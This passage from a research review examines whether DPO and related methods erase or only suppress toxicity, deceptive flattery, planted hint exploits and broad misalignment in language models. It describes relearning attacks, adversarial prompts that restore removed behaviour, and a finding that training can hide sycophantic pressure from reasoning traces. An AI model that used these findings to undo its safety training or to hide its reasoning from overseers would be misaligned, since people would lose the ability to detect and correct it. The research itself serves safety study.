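The evidence is most mixed on whether the two responses should differ only in the behaviour. The exploit pairs probably came closest to this, and DPO failed on them. The Gemma pairs were far from it. One preferred response, with a frustration score of 0, includes the words "I feel terrible for leading you on a wild goose chase". Razin and colleagues also found that preferred responses lose more probability when the model represents the two responses similarly, so close matching can be harmful. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents used near-identical examples in 55 per cent of their methods, but the experiments did not isolate the effect of doing so. Goodfire's retraining established a narrower point, that swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 8 per cent of the pairs changes the behaviour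 that DPO produces.

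## What stays in the model after the behaviour is suppressed

Most of the trials so far measured how often a behaviour occurred straight after training. A low rate does not show whether training erased whatever produces the behaviour or only made it harder to set off. To find out, researchers examine the model's weights and internal activations, and test how easily further training brings the behaviour back. The most detailed evidence of DPO's internal effects comes from work on toxic language.

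### Toxic vectors that DPO left in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium less toxic and then looked for what had changed. GPT-2 medium is a small open model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Every neuron has a key vector k, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to the model's internal state x, and a value vector v, which the neuron adds to that state. Together, a layer's neurons add

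Σ m_i v_i, where m_i = f( k_i · x ).

Here f is a fixed function and m_i is the activation of neuron i. Some value vectors make particular words more likely. To find the ones linked to toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, on about 560,000 online comments. It labelled 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly. The probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal space, and the 128 value vectors closest to that direction include many that make swear words and insults more likely.

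Each preference pair started from a Wikipedia sentence. The preferred response was GPT-2's own most likely continuation, and the rejected response was a continuation steered towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average score from an automatic toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

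DPO hardly changed the weights. Lee and colleagues compared every parameter with its original using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and every value was above 0.99. The toxic value vectors were also nearly unchanged, but they were activated less. Many tiny changes across the layers add up to an offset that moves the internal state away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so those neurons respond less. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's state, with no training, lowered toxicity to 0.245 at a similar perplexity, which fits this explanation.

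A short fine-tuning run normally changes the weights only slightly, so the similarity scores alone prove little. Two other results are stronger evidence. Lee and colleagues were able to restore the toxic output by reactivating the toxic neurons. In all three example prompts they print, the swear word that GPT-2 had ranked first was also still among the DPO model's five most likely next words. After "Holy", for instance, the DPO model writes "cow", but the swear word is still its fourth most likely choice.

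This was an easy case for DPO. The preferred response was GPT-2's own most likely text, so the reference model probably already favoured it on most pairs, and training only had to increase its margin over the rejected response. The loss did not require the model to lose its ability to produce toxic text.

### A change spread across the neurons

If DPO works by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons, then reducing it directly should have much the same effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Using activation patching, they set chosen neurons in each original model to their average activation after DPO and left everything else unchanged. The toxicity scores in the table come from a different detector, so they are not comparable with those above.

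| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons closest to the toxic direction account for 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17 per cent in Mistral and about 3 per cent in Llama and Gemma. Lee and colleagues' account is therefore incomplete even for the model they studied, and it explains almost none of the effect in Llama or Gemma.

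The rest of the effect is spread over the whole network. DPO slightly shifts the activations of all the neurons, and the shifts largely cancel. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons add less toxicity than before, while the others add more, and the small net reduction lowers the score. Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that add less toxicity into four groups, based on the sign of each neuron's activation and the sign of its value vector's component along the toxic direction. Multiplying these two numbers gives the neuron's contribution to toxicity.

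| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Original effect | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Adds toxicity | Activation falls, so it adds less |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Reduces toxicity | Activation falls, so it reduces more |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Reduces toxicity | Activation rises, so it reduces more |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Adds toxicity | Activation rises, so it adds less |

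Lee and colleagues considered only the group in the first row. Yang and colleagues patched the groups one after another, and in three of the four models the group in the last row produced the largest drop in the score. In Mistral, patching the first group lowered the score only from 0.507 to 0.502, and adding the last group lowered it to 0.307.

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, but slightly less in Llama and Gemma. Beating DPO this way is less impressive than it sounds, because the four groups include only neurons whose change reduced toxicity and leave out the DPO changes that increased it. The patched models were also slightly worse than the DPO models at matching the real continuations of Wikipedia sentences.

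Yang and colleagues built a method that needs neither training nor preference pairs. It slightly raises or lowers activations depending on the direction of each value vector. At the gentlest setting they report, it equalled DPO's toxicity score in Llama and improved on it in the other three models, but the match to the Wikipedia text was again worse. The result supports their description of how DPO works and suggests that DPO needs to alter little. A change made up of many small, partly cancelling shifts seems easy to disturb, but neither toxicity analysis measured how quickly further training would disturb it.

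### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the internal basis of toxicity with the same kind of pairs that DPO uses. Their method, REPO, attaches a small classifier, the discriminator, to the model's last layer. For each token, the discriminator estimates the probability q that the model's internal state came from a toxic continuation. The loss for the language model is

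L = α L_retain − (1 − α) L_disc,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. L_retain is the average KL divergence between the reference model's next-token probabilities and the trained model's, measured only on the harmless continuations. L_disc is the discriminator's own loss, which averages −log q over toxic tokens and −log(1 − q) over harmless ones. The discriminator trains to lower L_disc while the language model trains to raise it. When the discriminator can do no better than guess, q is 0.5 everywhere and L_disc is log 2, or 0.69.

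The reasoning is that the last layer's state determines the probabilities of the next token. If that state is the same on a toxic continuation as on a harmless one, the model has no basis for continuing with toxic text. REPO also avoids the reference gap, because its push against toxic text depends on whether the discriminator can still recognise that text, not on how far the model has moved from its starting point. REPO uses the reference model only on harmless text, where a developer wants the model to stay as it was.

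Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues compared REPO with DPO, NPO and two methods that act on internal states. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the states for toxic text in random directions, and circuit breakers try to interrupt the internal processes that lead to harmful text. The next table gives toxicity for GPT-2 medium and then Gemma 2B on the prompts that Lee and colleagues used. The original models scored 0.513 and 0.486 respectively.

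| Method | After training | After 10 toxic examples | After 1,000 harmless examples | Under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 / 0.215 | 0.294 / 0.257 | 0.207 / 0.216 | 0.208 / 0.217 |
| DPO | 0.224 / 0.244 | 0.357 / 0.304 | 0.237 / 0.304 | 0.660 / 0.269 |
| NPO | 0.230 / 0.439 | 0.377 / 0.461 | 0.245 / 0.453 | 0.347 / 0.472 |
| RMU | 0.363 / 0.356 | 0.463 / 0.579 | 0.362 / 0.344 | 0.389 / 0.358 |
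| Circuit breakers | 0.332 / 0.412 | 0.678 / 0.402 | 0.314 / 0.421 | 0.393 / 0.428 |

Straight after training, DPO was close behind REPO and well ahead of both methods that act on internal states. The gap between DPO and REPO was much larger under the adversarial prompts, which a computer search optimises to restore the old behaviour. These prompts had almost no effect on REPO but made the DPO version of GPT-2 more toxic than the model had been before any training. In Gemma, the same attack raised DPO's score by only 0.025, so this weakness varies greatly between models.

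REPO's advantage over DPO is smaller under relearning. Retraining on ten toxic examples restored 46 per cent of the toxicity that DPO had removed from GPT-2 and 29 per cent of what REPO had removed. On text like the training pairs, toxicity scores rose by almost the same amount under both methods, by 0.056 for DPO and 0.053 for REPO in GPT-2, and by 0.023 and 0.025 in Gemma. REPO finished lower on this text because it had started lower. Another attack leaves the weights unchanged and cancels the direction in which training moved the model's internal states. It raised the GPT-2 score slightly more under REPO than under DPO.

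The DPO-trained Gemma model has identical scores after further training on toxic examples and on harmless ones, on both sets of test prompts. This may be a copying error, so it would be unwise to conclude from it that harmless training undoes DPO.

REPO reduced toxicity in GPT-2 small from 0.512 to 0.191 with little loss of fluency, as perplexity rose only from 28.0 to 28.2. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues dropped the discriminator and kept only a supervised term on harmless text, toxicity was still 0.445 and perplexity rose to 45.8. MMLU scores barely differed between methods, and every version of Gemma scored within a point of the original's 41.8 per cent.

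Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues describe DPO as suppressing output and REPO as erasing the representation behind it. The claim about REPO is probably too strong, because its loss only requires one small classifier to fail at one layer, and earlier layers may still distinguish toxic text. Toxicity ended at 0.240 with a linear classifier and 0.191 with a two-layer one, which suggests that a weak classifier misses information that a stronger one would find. The evidence does support the more modest claim that training on internal states left less for some attacks to recover.

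### Ten examples of deception

Shallow removal also occurs with methods other than DPO. Tang and Khanna ran their relearning tests on models treated with distillation and PACT, both forms of SFT. Each relearning step used a single deceptive answer. The table shows the percentage of held-out questions on which their program flagged a false claim, which was 71.1% for QwQ and 63.1% for R1 before any removal.

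| | QwQ, distillation | QwQ, PACT | R1, distillation | R1, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After removal | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| After ten examples from the forget set | 65.2 | 59.3 | 82.5 | 78.6 |
| After ten examples on unseen questions | 78.8 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 77.7 |

Ten examples were enough to raise R1's rate of flattery above its original level. The attacker did not need the original data, since questions the model had never trained on worked just as well. The audited rates were lower but still high, at 52 per cent after examples from the forget set and 61 to 69 per cent after the unseen questions. In the untouched models, the same ten examples produced flattery on only 44 per cent (QwQ) and 31 per cent (R1) of the questions they had answered honestly, so the repaired models had kept some of their tendency to flatter.

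When QwQ was distilled with an adapter four times the size, or for a full epoch of 2,366 steps instead of 500, it relearned the behaviour just as quickly. Harmless training did little to bring the behaviour back: after 100 steps on the model's own honest answers to related questions, the distilled models showed it at rates of 2.2 per cent (QwQ) and 5.8 per cent (R1).

Tang and Khanna's probes suggest why the repair was so fragile. A simple classifier could still identify pressured prompts from the distilled model's internal state, with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy at the layers tested. The direction that separates pressured from neutral prompts had hardly changed in an early layer but had reversed in a late one. There, the average position of pressured prompts along that direction went from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in R1. The model still detects the pressure, then applies a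 late correction that a few updates can cancel. This resembles the offset that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2, although the model, behaviour and training method were all different.

These relearning tests did not include DPO. Its preferred response is the same text that distillation uses as a target, so there is little reason to expect DPO to remove the behaviour more thoroughly. One result suggests it might. When Tang and Khanna added a term to distillation that lowers the probability of the deceptive answer, as DPO and NPO do, the deception rate after training on ten examples from the forget set was only 3.3 per cent in QwQ and 4.9 per cent in R1. The deceptive answer may simply have become too improbable for ten steps to bring it back. Training on twenty-five examples raised the rate to 78.4 per cent in QwQ.

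They also tried simulating the attack during training. At every step, a copy of the model takes 16 steps of relearning, and the method then updates the real model so that the copy would still have answered honestly. This requires ten times as much computation. It kept the rate after ten examples to 4.0 per cent in QwQ and 10.7 per cent in R1. With 25 examples, the protection failed completely in QwQ, where the rate reached 85.7 per cent, but the rate in R1 rose only to 24.3 per cent. The protection also failed when the attack used a higher learning rate than the simulation had allowed for. The hardened models followed harmless system-prompt instructions less often than models distilled on the same data without the simulation (70.6 against 89.4 per cent in QwQ, 45.0 against 64.2 per cent in R1).

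### Relearning from harmless text

Facts can also come back after training on text that does not contain them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that most of the advantage an earlier benchmark had reported for text on the same topic disappeared when the model was trained for the same number of steps on each set of text. The benchmark's sets had differed in size, so the model had received more updates from some than from others. With the steps equalised, a model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter recovered about as much from placeholder Latin as from descriptions of Harry and his friends.

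Their own tests used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. They first made a Llama-2-7B model unlearn ten authors, then tested whether further training would make it give those authors' full names again. Some runs trained it on other facts about the same ten people, such as where they were born. Others trained it on questions about different people, worded like the test questions ("What is the full name of the author born in...?"). The similarly worded questions brought back more of the forgotten names with every unlearning method they tried. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a handful of updates on these questions restored the names, while training on facts about the same authors restored nothing.

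Nearly all the answers in TOFU open with "The full name of the author is", and unlearning lowers the probability of that phrase much more than the probability of the name. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the phrase, a model that no longer gave the names unprompted completed about 90 per cent of them. The loss can therefore fall mainly through changes to the wording in practice, as it can in theory when DPO sums its margin over a long response.

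Rewording the questions in the forget set largely fixed this. With varied phrasings, the completion rate fell to 30 per cent after 25 steps of unlearning and to zero after that, and after 50 steps similarly worded questions no longer brought the names back. The model also retained more information about the other authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16. A developer building DPO pairs could vary the wording in the same way, though Yoon and colleagues tested this only with unlearning methods.

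Yoon and colleagues included DPO in their relearning tests, along with SFT on replies such as "I don't know". Both methods stopped the model giving the names sooner than gradient ascent or NPO did. However, models trained with either method recovered the ability to give the names almost completely within a few steps of harmless training, while those treated with gradient ascent and NPO recovered less throughout. The researchers conclude that such safety training often masks information instead of erasing it.

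This fits the earlier calculation for refusals, in which the DPO loss nearly saturates mostly because the refusal becomes more likely. Any training that rewards answering similar questions then undoes the refusal, and the model can still give the answer. The result should not be extended to every use of DPO. When the preferred response is an honest answer, there is no reason to expect harmless training on honest answers to undo it. Tang and Khanna saw almost no return of deception in that situation, though they used distillation, not DPO.

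### Training a model to recover

He and colleagues, whose implanted exploit appeared among the earlier trials, also studied which clean-up methods last. They did not test DPO, but their results help show what a lasting repair may need. They built two kinds of model organism. One follows a planted hint on multiple-choice questions, as in the hidden-objectives study. Its reasoning refers to the hint partway through, then continues as if the model were working normally. The other kind misbehaves much more widely. After GPT-OSS-20B was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, 29.5 per cent of its answers to unrelated open-ended questions were misaligned.

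Hints are easy to target, so the clean-up data for the first organism consisted of 1,000 questions with hints, each paired with sound reasoning and a correct answer. No particular feature of the prompt triggers the second organism's behaviour, so no comparable data exists for it. He and colleagues instead used 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

Their method, PEARL, is a variant of GRPO. It first collects misbehaving responses from the model organism and cuts each at a random point. During training, the model sometimes answers from the beginning and sometimes continues from one of these openings, in which case the reward is based on what it writes next. This is meant to teach the model to recover after it has started to misbehave. Prefix-SFT uses the same openings but trains the model on a fixed correction.

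He and colleagues then continued training each repaired model in two ways. One reused the data that had created the fault, as an attacker might. The other used 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems, as an ordinary developer might. The table gives GPT-OSS-20B's misbehaviour rate as a percentage. In the last two columns, GRPO and PEARL began with a short round of SFT.

| Method | Hints: after clean-up | Hints: after 2,000 bad examples | Hints: after reasoning data | Broad: after clean-up | Broad: after 18,000 bad examples |
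|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 35.5 | 11.1 | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 35.4 | not reported | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 36.3 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 21.8 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

A low fault rate after clean-up did not reliably predict how well the repair would last. SFT and GRPO started within a point of each other on the broad fault, but SFT ended at more than twice GRPO's rate. Prefix-SFT started below both and finished close to SFT, so the bad openings alone do not explain PEARL's durability. Training the model on its own continuations also seems to matter.

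Training on reasoning data roughly doubled the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B followed hints after SFT or GRPO. In the hidden-objectives study, however, later SFT reduced the exploits in two smaller models. In Qwen3-4B, where GRPO had failed to remove the exploit, later SFT cut the exploit rate from 74.8 to 5.2 per cent. Ordinary training can evidently strengthen or weaken a partly removed behaviour. The broad fault did not return after training on reasoning data under any method He and colleagues tried.

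PEARL was not always the best method. In Qwen3-4B, SFT held out better against 2,000 bad examples, which makes sense for a fault whose trigger the clean-up data could target directly. PEARL also generates up to three times as many responses as GRPO, but when He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number per prompt, it still reached 1.5 per cent after 18,000 examples of insecure code, against PEARL's 0.1. Another worry is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and judged the result for the broad fault, though three other judges ranked the methods in the same order after 18,000 examples.

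The same experiment suggests that repaired models don't always relearn quickly. A copy of GPT-OSS-20B that had never been misaligned went from 1.5 to 26.5 per cent after the same 18,000 examples of insecure code, and all four methods in the table ended well below that. Clean-up with general safety data seems to have made the model harder to corrupt than it had been at the start. Tang and Khanna's models showed the reverse, so a developer can't assume either outcome without running the comparison.

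Ordinary DPO gives a model no practice at recovering from a bad opening, which PEARL adds. The preferred response in each pair is good throughout and the rejected one is bad throughout, so neither shows a recovery. This may be why DPO did poorly in two earlier tests, Gemma's frustrated conversations and the prefilling attacks on Llama, which both started the model partway through a bad response. A developer could build pairs that share a bad opening and differ only in what follows. The results from He and colleagues make this worth trying, but they don't test it.

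### Misbehaviour that moves into the reasoning

A reasoning model can stop giving the wrong answer while still reasoning towards it. He and colleagues checked for this on 30 questions with planted hints. They showed a judge model the reasoning without the final answer and asked which option it pointed to. In the original model organism, 33 per cent of the responses that ended with the correct answer had reasoning that pointed to the hinted one. After clean-up the figure was at most 7 per cent for every method, which is no more than two responses with so few questions, and close to zero for PEARL. Clean-up had therefore not simply moved the exploit from the final answer into the reasoning.

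The opposite kind of concealment, where the answer changes and the reasoning no longer mentions that the prompt asked for flattery, is harder to rule out. Tang and Khanna's simulated attacks made this concealment worse. Plain distillation had already removed most mentions of the user from the reasoning traces, and with the simulated attacks added as protection, only 7 per cent of traces in QwQ and 4 per cent in R1 still had one. A person reading those traces would rarely learn that the prompt had asked for flattery, even when the model still gave in.

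DPO penalises the reasoning directly if the rejected response includes it. After this kind of training, R1's traces almost stopped mentioning the user. Leaving the reasoning out of the rejected response would remove the direct penalty, but the reasoning could still change because the model computes it with the same weights as its answers. The check that He and colleagues used is easy enough to run whenever DPO is used to remove a behaviour from a reasoning model, alongside a count of how often the reasoning still mentions the pressure.
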